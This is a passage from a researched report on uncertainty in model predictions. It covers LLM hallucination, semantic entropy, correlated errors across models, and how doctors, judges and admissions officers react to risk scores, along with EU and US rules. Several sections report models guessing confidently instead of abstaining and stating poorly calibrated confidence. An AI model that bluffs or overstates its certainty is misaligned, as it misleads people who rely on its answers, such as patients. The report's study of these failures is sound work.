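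Their proof relates a model's errors in writing statements to its errors in judging them. The judging test uses an even mix of true and false statements, and a statement counts as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of falsehoods in the model's own writing is at least about twice the share of statements it misjudges in this test, provided the model is roughly calibrated and possible false statements far outnumber true ones. Birthdays meet the second condition because each person has 364 wrong dates.

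Other errors come from the model's design. In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. They attribute counting errors like this to a poor model, so more text of the same kind might not correct them.

Applicability uncertainty arises when someone asks about a place or period that the training text covers poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. Only one correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling, which the researchers think came too late for the training data.

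| Feature of a language model | Closest source | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Few training texts mention the fact | Estimation | Users cannot retrain the model on other texts |
| Developers choose the design and instructions | Model choice | Users change the instructions with every question |
| The law or medical advice has changed | Applicability | Little |
| The provider releases a new version | Applicability | The model changes, even if its users do not |
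| The software picks tokens at random | Training-run variation | It happens at every use |
| The question leaves out a needed fact | A finding that nobody recorded | The system can ask for it |
| Many different answers are acceptable | None | There is no single outcome to predict |

Barreñada and colleagues could measure the sources of uncertainty because they trained 59,400 models themselves. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial language model can do that with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. A hospital can draw many answers from one such model, but it can't tell from them how much the answer would differ if Anthropic had trained the model on another sample of text.

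A new version of a model can also behave differently even if its name barely changes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but that difference is within the margin of error. A hospital that had set its safeguards for Mythos 5 would need to test them again. If a provider makes such a change without announcing it, the hospital won't know to retest.

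### Asking the same question twice

Temperature controls how freely the software picks among tokens. Developers can reduce the random variation by setting it to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The text can still change between runs. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

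The underlying reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In an example from a forum post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The Thinking Machines paper, which Willison (2025) quotes, found that the main cause is server load, although many people had blamed chips that finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the number of people using the service. All the runs matched when the code gave the same result for any batch size, but this took about 34% more computing, according to Morph.

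Zhang and Chu found that rounding changed very few yes-or-no decisions. Generated text is more sensitive to rounding, because one different token changes the context for every token after it. Still, 80 different texts may contain fewer than 80 different answers, since many may differ only in phrasing.

The wording of a prompt can change the answers too. Kalai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test, and it got 37% right. When they also told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should always make its best guess, it got 46% right. Much of the gain probably came from questions it would otherwise have declined to answer.

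### Ten answers grouped by meaning

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities (*Semantic Energy*, 2025). Anna could in principle use it as a measure of confidence, but it depends heavily on the answer's length. If every token has a probability of 0.90, a 4-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. This measure also mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. A model that is equally likely to write "seven days" and "a week" assigns each a probability of at most 0.50, even if it never gives any other answer.

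Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in its best-known form in 2024, deals with the phrasing problem. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group them by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges. *HalluScan* (2026) estimates each group's probability as its share of the answers. If Anna's question gets ten answers, all worded differently, a group's estimated probability is the number of answers in it divided by ten.

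| Meaning | Answers | Share | Share × log₂(1 / share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop five days before | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Stop seven days before | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Stop two days before | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.295 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 if they had ten different meanings. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, the entropy would be 3.32 bits here too, because no two have the same wording.

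The grouping rule affects the result. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) turns each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists have a similarity above 0.75. That rule might group two answers that differ only in "five" and "seven", although the difference matters to a surgeon. Merging the groups for those two answers would reduce the entropy to 0.47 bits. Ten samples can also miss rare answers. If the model gives a fourth answer 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) suggests drawing more answers until the estimate is good enough.

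Longer texts are harder to group. Two legal opinions can reach the same conclusion but cite different laws, one of which doesn't exist. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore scores one claim at a time, by checking whether each of 25 other answers supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The Colombian study shows why single claims need checking. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model's free-text answers scored above 0.45 out of 1 for average agreement with an expert's, which is different from the share of answers that were right. In a subset the researchers examined more closely, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct.

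### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling works best when a model has no information about the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The entropy was 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three answers. Its ten answers about "DEEPSEEK" were also all wrong, but they were all 2 or 3, so their entropy was at most 1 bit. A rule that flagged anything above 1.2 bits would flag Anna's answer, which might be right, but not the wrong counts.

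If all ten answers contain the same error, the entropy is 0. *Reliability Scales Inversely* points out that the method depends only on the model's own distribution, so more samples won't help. Comparing fifty copies of Model A has the same weakness.

Kalai and colleagues provide a rough measure of how common repeated errors are. On the SimpleQA questions, each of four models wrote two answers and then judged whether they were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, one of which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

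| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so its remaining errors may have been ones it was more likely to repeat. Each model judged its own answers, so some of the errors that got through may have been contradictions it missed. Even so, a second answer from the same model is weak protection against a confident mistake.

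### Stated confidence and internal signals

A simpler method is to ask the model to state how sure it is, either in words such as "probably" or as a number. Researchers can check the calibration of these numbers as they would for a risk model.

Reviews disagree about how well calibrated language models are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Both can be correct, because confidence is easier to calibrate when a model chooses among fixed options than when it writes an answer from scratch.

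Kalai and colleagues tested the confidence of the same four models by looking at when they chose to answer. They told the models that declining a question would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer in one test and 90% in another. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% likely to be right. In both tests, all four models scored worse than if they had declined every question, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right in the first test and fewer than 90% in the second. The models declined more often when the reward for declining was higher, which suggests they had some usable information about their own reliability, but they still answered too often.

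Researchers can also look for that information inside the network. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trained a simple linear model (a probe) to predict semantic entropy from the network's internal activity as it processes a question, so the software needs one pass instead of ten answers. But a probe that predicts semantic entropy well will also give a low score to errors the model repeats, just as semantic entropy does. Researchers could instead train the probe on answers known to be right or wrong, though it might then fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. Either way, Anna's hospital couldn't build a probe for a commercial model unless the provider gave it access to the model's internal activity.

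### Why training rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods that raise these scores, and so favour models that guess.

Penalising errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer loses L points, the break-even calculation used for Anna's surgery shows that a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.50, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.90.

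The consistency check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. They recommend adding such rules to existing tests. Their experiment supports the claim about incentives, but they didn't retrain any model, so it can't show how much hallucination would fall if tests changed. They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so training would still reward confident answers even if tests changed.

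Recent models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, Zieminski reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers. When GPT-5.5 failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 86% of the time. This hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, so out of every 100 questions it got 57 right, got about 37 wrong and declined about 6. Someone who can check every answer might prefer GPT-5.5, but a patient who can't might be better off with a model that answers less often.

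### When several models agree

Zieminski recommends checking important answers with a second model. This can reveal an error that one model repeats, just as Model B revealed the problem with Model A's estimate for Anna. The check works less well if both models make the same mistakes.

In the Colombian study, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that overlap would occur by chance. If five models chose at random among three wrong options, the most popular option would attract 56% of them on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, at least about double the chance rate. More accurate models shared more of their errors. If two models are both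 wrong on 10 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, checking whether the models agree will miss 6 errors.

A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a lawyer who didn't know which model was best. Shared errors did limit it, since a vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would get about 98% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't support the researchers' inference that the models collectively know the answers. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

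Complete agreement was more informative. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on 5, so when they all chose the same option, they were right at least 95% of the time. But they all agreed on at most 100 questions, so a lawyer would have to check the other two-thirds some other way.

### Old categories or new ones

*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts doesn't suit conversations. One of its objections applies to any model. Suppose only two models of Anna's tumour remain plausible, one certain that it is benign and the other certain that it is malignant. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of plausible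 models left. The paper also cites experiments in which the rank correlations between estimates of the two parts were 0.8 to 0.999.

Their other objection concerns chatbots. Anna asked when to stop her blood thinner but didn't name the drug. Suppose that five days is right for one drug, seven for another and two for a third. The probability of each answer is then

P(answer) = sum over drugs of P(answer given the drug) × P(drug).

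If the 1.3 bits of entropy come entirely from the missing name, the ten answers will all agree once Anna supplies it. If they still disagree, the model lacks the medical information. The entropy is the same in both cases, but the remedy is different. Kirchhof and colleagues call the first case underspecification. They argue that it is neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic, because reducing it depends on whether the chatbot asks for the name and Anna knows it.

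Supporters of the older categories can reply that those categories already cover this. In the account by Gruber and colleagues, adding a new blood marker showed that some of what had counted as chance was information the old model had left out, and adding the name of the drug does the same here. Kalai and colleagues also explain the wrong birthdays and letter counts with standard learning theory, without new categories.

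The reply works for a missing fact, but not when the task is unclear. Anna might want a number of days, an explanation of the risks or the name of someone to call. Until that is clear, the chatbot has no outcome to assign a probability to. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. They also cite a test in which the best model identified ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That model was GPT-3.5, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

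They want chatbots to ask follow-up questions and explain any remaining doubt. "Five days if you take the first drug, two if you take the third" is more useful to Anna than "five days, 60% confident". The explanation would have to match what the model outputs when sampled, not just list possibilities that often appear in similar texts. They accept that numbers are better when another program decides whether to withhold an answer, and that the old terms are still useful in training, such as for choosing which new data to collect.

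Both approaches need further work for agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps, such as searching records and booking appointments. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research still concerns single questions, and calls for a new framework. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 36% chance of getting them all right. The agent may correct some of its mistakes, but a confidence score for the last step alone would not reveal an error in an earlier one.

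## Whether reported uncertainty changes people's decisions

Showing Anna's surgeon an interval around the 0.20, or a note that another good model gives 0.05, might not change her decision, or might make it worse. Researchers have tested such displays on doctors, drivers and volunteers, mostly in small experiments. In a related but much larger field experiment, researchers tested whether experts' decisions depend on which of two similarly accurate models they see.

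### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a highly selective American university in 2022. Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications and saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each one. A 10 meant that a model had ranked the applicant among the 10% of the pool most likely to be admitted. The researchers had trained two models of the same type, one on applicants from the previous year and the other on applicants from the previous two years. In one validation test the models' AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.88, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the new applicants.

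For each application, the researchers showed the officers only one of the two scores, chosen at random. Nobody could say in advance which score was better, so the researchers were not deliberately giving some applicants a misleadingly low score, which would have been unethical.

When the two scores differed, officers admitted 4.4% of the applicants whose higher score they saw and 4.0% of those whose lower score they saw. The difference was 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, 95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on decisions. But few of these applicants got in, so a small absolute effect could still matter to them. An effect at the top of the interval, 1.1 points, would raise an applicant's chance from 4.0% to 5.1%, an increase of more than a quarter. Across the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores,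 it would amount to about 150 places, and the university admitted only about 1,060 people from the whole pool.

The results by size of disagreement are another reason for caution. If officers relied on the score, its effect should grow with the gap between the two scores. Lee and colleagues saw no such pattern, but some of their published estimates have the wrong sign. Among applicants whom the one-year model scored three points higher, officers admitted 5.3% when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. The effect for this group should be +3.7 percentage points, but it was published as −3.7. The table below is recalculated from the published admission rates and combines applicants regardless of which model gave the higher score.

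| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 (0.7) |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 to 6 | 1,782 | 3.5% | 2.8% | −0.7 (0.8) |

Across all gaps of two to six points combined, the higher score raised admission by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 1 of 100 such experiments. However, nobody planned this grouping in advance, and the effect disappears at the widest gaps, where it should be strongest. Lee and colleagues also report no effect among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The experiment makes a large average effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that the choice of model made no difference.

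The experiment also can't show why any effect was small. Officers may have given the score little weight, or used it but ignored modest differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, but the models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions, so the rates would have risen even if no officer had looked at the score. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and they used the score only as a rough guide to which files needed attention, with no cut-off. Nobody told them that a second model disagreed, so the experiment tests how officers treat a score that could easily have been different, but not what they would do if they knew that.

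### Scores with a cut-off

Judges have responded more strongly to risk scores when a cut-off turns the score into advice. Kentucky judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy began recommending against money bail (money a defendant must post to leave jail) when the risk was low or moderate. The method for calculating risk stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. Near the cut-off, the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to decide against money bail.

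These figures account for some judges having ignored the risk levels before the policy. The recommendation affected even cases where judges learned nothing new from the risk level. Among people with minor charges and no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that a judge who follows a recommendation expects less blame if the defendant commits another crime.

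Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found a similar effect on sentencing in Virginia. Nonviolent offenders who scored just below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. They were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Two people just either side of the cut-off have nearly the same risk score, so a slightly different model could have swapped their recommendations.

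Virginia's judges still used their own discretion. Fewer than half of the offenders with a recommendation against incarceration avoided it, and judges were often lenient with young people who had high scores. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool scores defendants on their age and criminal history and leads to a recommendation for or against cash bail. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where they saw it and 69.9% of the 943 where they did not. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so the tool probably changed some decisions. But the judges' error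 rate stayed the same, and following the tool in every case would have produced more errors of some kinds, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have reoffended.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature and conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. That seems right for overall outcomes, but the effects near the cut-offs in Kentucky and Virginia were larger. If the software at Anna's hospital prints "refer" at a risk of 0.10 or more, her position is closer to a Kentucky defendant's than to a college applicant's. Model A's 0.05 and Model B's 0.35 would produce opposite recommendations, and a surgeon who worries about blame may follow whichever one she sees.

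### Doctors who see the uncertainty

Judges in the court studies did not see how uncertain a score was. Medical experiments have shown experts a model's uncertainty, but this does not reliably stop them from accepting its mistakes. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. In 12 of their 30 responses to wrong classifications, the experts agreed with the model. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who trusted the scores would have been more inclined to agree. The experts always saw an uncertainty score, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without one.

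Incorrect advice can lower accuracy more than correct advice raises it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases, first alone and then with a model's advice. Their average accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised it by about 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by about 7. At those rates, the advice helps on average only if it is correct more than about 70% of the time. A good uncertainty display would lead doctors to discount incorrect advice but not correct advice.

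Some evidence suggests that confidence scores can help users adjust their trust appropriately. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), users of a breast cancer system reported less trust when it showed low confidence than when it showed no confidence score. High confidence made no clear difference to trust. However, users who report less trust in a system may still follow its advice. A version that marked the tumour's location and gave probability estimates also increased users' stress.

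The most encouraging result with experts comes from a randomised study of 227 radiologists, which Pranav Rajpurkar presented at a conference. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a report on the meeting, errors fell by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident. He proposes using both levels of confidence to decide when a radiologist should see the model's output. This way, the radiologist has no extra number to interpret. However, the report summarises the study only briefly, and the approach depends on the model being right when it is confident.

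General practitioners may pay more attention to the upper end of a range than to the lower end. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, GPs judged patients' risk of cancer, then saw an algorithm's single estimate and could change their minds. The odds that they changed their referral decision were about three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote that a low result "doesn't really influence" whether they change their answer, but a high one does. British guidance sets the threshold for referral at 3%, according to *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*. If doctors treat intervals the way they treated single estimates, a patient with a risk of 2% and an interval from 1% to 5% might get a referral that the 2% estimate does not justify.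 Nobody in the referral experiment saw an interval, so this is only a possibility.

Showing uncertainty can also make people less confident without making their decisions worse. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study of staffing forecasts, found that participants were less confident in their decisions when the forecast showed its uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. But confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so a hospital shouldn't reject a display just because it makes staff feel less sure. In earlier studies, prediction intervals had instead increased confidence.

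Researchers have often tested uncertainty displays together with other aids, which makes the results hard to interpret. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* always showed the model's certainty with a heatmap of the suspicious area, and presented the types of assistance in the same order. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the certainty display from that of the heatmap.

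### Accuracy figures, sets and marked words

Average accuracy is the simplest figure to report, but people do not necessarily use it well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants (about 27, judging from the published test statistics) answered difficult questions after learning that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they could have got about 76% right by always copying it. Unlike the medical experts, who agreed with too many wrong answers, these participants rejected too many right ones. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their accuracy further.

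A prediction set gives people a shortlist of possible answers for a particular case. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people can use these sets effectively. It also criticizes an earlier comparison in which the experimenters hand-picked images, including some for which the model's top answer was wrong. A shortlist will naturally look better than a single answer when that answer is wrong.

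Some researchers have proposed letting experts choose only from the prediction set. With a single cut-off, Anna's set contained only "benign". A surgeon limited to that set could not act on an observation that the model did not record. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that organisations often keep people involved because they can adapt when conditions change, and a strict rule would remove that benefit. It also warns against using one experiment to decide which coverage rate or method works best for people in general.

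Showing a language model's uncertainty can change how much people check its answers as well as what they believe. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made participants agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting its errors. A single rating for the whole answer and ratings for the relationships it described each made participants less confident in their own final answers.

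The relationship ratings also led participants to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Participants said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, but they did not agree with it more often. If Anna's chatbot rated its advice about her blood thinner as fairly certain, she might be less likely to call the hospital to check. In that case, a poorly calibrated rating would do more harm than no rating, and language models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated.

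Hedging in words can also change how much people rely on an answer, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). Its review of controlled studies found that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. Conversation records are harder to interpret because they show what users typed next but usually not what they believed or decided.

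Longer use outside the laboratory may give different results again. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested a tool that showed gig drivers estimates in different forms during their normal work. The expectation was that ranges would reduce trust and reliance, but the effects varied with how the tool presented uncertainty. The drivers' stated trust also had no significant effect on their reliance on the tool.

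### Trust and worry among patients

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which members of the public read about environmental health risks given as ranges. Across these studies, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as the opposite. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust. Women with more education were more accepting of the interval and generally thought patients should see it.

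In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, many members of the public said a personal risk score was uncertain anyway. This did not seem to reduce their trust in the tool's guidance, and some thought the range around the score was unnecessary. Doubts about whether the underlying data were accurate and reliable did seem to reduce trust. A general warning that "the data may be unreliable" could therefore reduce trust more than a range would, although the interviews were not designed to compare the two.

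With a range, Anna can also see whether any of the plausible risks fall below her threshold. If she hears only that the estimate is uncertain, she has to guess.

Adding a verbal confidence rating to a numerical range can also change decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people become more risk-averse when they see both. Its own experiment tests this by having participants use forecast charts to decide whether to turn off an electrical circuit, where turning it off is the cautious choice. In Anna's case, a cautious patient might choose specialist surgery to avoid missing a cancer, or refuse it to avoid an unneeded operation, so a doctor can't assume that "low confidence" will push every patient in the same direction.

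The evidence on anxiety is weaker. In the COVID-19 interviews, many people and many primary care physicians thought the tool could cause worry, but they were talking about the whole tool, including the risk. One physician thought it would help in talking to patients who were more worried than they needed to be. The interviews can't show how much worry comes from the range and how much from learning the risk.

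Frequencies, unlike a range, address outcome uncertainty. Patient materials often show a risk of 0.20 as 100 small figures with 20 coloured in, and some scatter the coloured figures to suggest chance. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, an early guide for people who design such materials, reports that pictures and text about randomness did not significantly change how large people thought a risk was, but in one study made them less sure of the estimate. A scattered picture may therefore make Anna doubt the 0.20 itself.

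### From volunteers to experts

Unlike most volunteers in experiments, experts often have information that a model lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow an algorithm when its displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had no uncertainty display, so they must have noticed the problem in some other way. A volunteer who has only the information given to the model has to rely on the uncertainty display.

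Laboratory tasks also leave out much of what makes expert decisions difficult. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that volunteers who predict reoffending receive short, consistent and relevant descriptions, while judges work with police reports, victim statements and other material. Volunteers in one well-known study also learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which probably made them more accurate. A surgeon may wait weeks for a diagnosis, and may never get one if she doesn't operate, so she has fewer chances to learn how far to trust an uncertainty score. Unlike the volunteers, she may also face complaints or lawsuits if she departs from a recommendation.

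A display that helps volunteers could be useless or harmful in a clinic. For experts, the best-supported approach so far is to use the model's confidence to decide when to show its prediction. This also addresses a complaint from doctors, such as the radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* who said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A numerical interval suits a surgeon who has a threshold and can order another test, but there is little direct evidence that surgeons use intervals correctly. Evidence supports using prediction sets to choose between several answers, but they suit a decision like Anna's less well. For patients, the evidence favours offering a range to those who want one, because the same interval can reassure one person and confuse another.

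## What rules ask for and what a report on one prediction should contain

Few laws or guidelines require anyone to report how uncertain a single prediction is. Most concern a model's average performance. Two practices outside medicine address individual cases. Regulators use forms for computer predictions about chemicals, and written warnings accompany risk scores in Wisconsin courts. Both have features worth copying in a report on Anna's 0.20.

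### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a safety assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires those instructions to cover known circumstances that could affect the accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups and the specifications for its inputs.

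Anna's hospital would probably learn from such instructions the model's AUROC and whether to enter solid tissue by diameter or by volume. The second detail could prevent a serious error. But the instructions are the same for every patient, so they can't show that Anna's estimate is less certain than another woman's. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no figure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

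*Article 14* comes closer to the individual case. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions an interval, a comparison with other models or any other measure of uncertainty for a single output. One could reasonably argue that Article 14 implies such a measure, because a surgeon can't decide whether to use Anna's 0.20 without knowing how well supported it is. But the article applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could reply that a clear manual is enough.

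These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as university admissions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company can generally keep selling a system it put on the market by the relevant date without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same.

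The duties may also be reduced before they take effect, so Articles 13 to 15 may never apply in full to a model like Anna's. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where it will limit the duties because a product's own safety rules give equal protection. The law firm briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (Taylor Wessing, 2026) describes a pending proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework. The European Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

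*Article 86* applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III. The health entries there concern eligibility for public healthcare and the triage of emergency patients, so Anna's planned operation probably falls outside them.

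It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect anyway, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

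*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 as worded may not ensure this when good models disagree. A university could tell a rejected applicant exactly how her score affected the decision without mentioning that a second, equally accurate model had given her a higher score.

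### US device rules and research guidelines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals. Exempt software may not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information to support a professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the recommendation. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, is not binding.

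Anna's model might qualify for the exemption, since her doctor types in measurements and the software never processes the scan. If the developers published the formula, the surgeon could see how Anna's findings produced 0.20. The surgeon still wouldn't know that another sample of patients could have produced 0.07 or 0.46, because the exemption concerns the reasons for a recommendation and not its uncertainty.

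For software that isn't exempt, manufacturers mostly submit evidence of performance across groups of patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends reporting that performance with confidence intervals and for subgroups of patients. No general US device rule requires manufacturers to show the uncertainty of one patient's result. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get planned changes to a device authorised in advance, so a model can change without a new application for each update. This is a good reason to print the model's version number beside every prediction.

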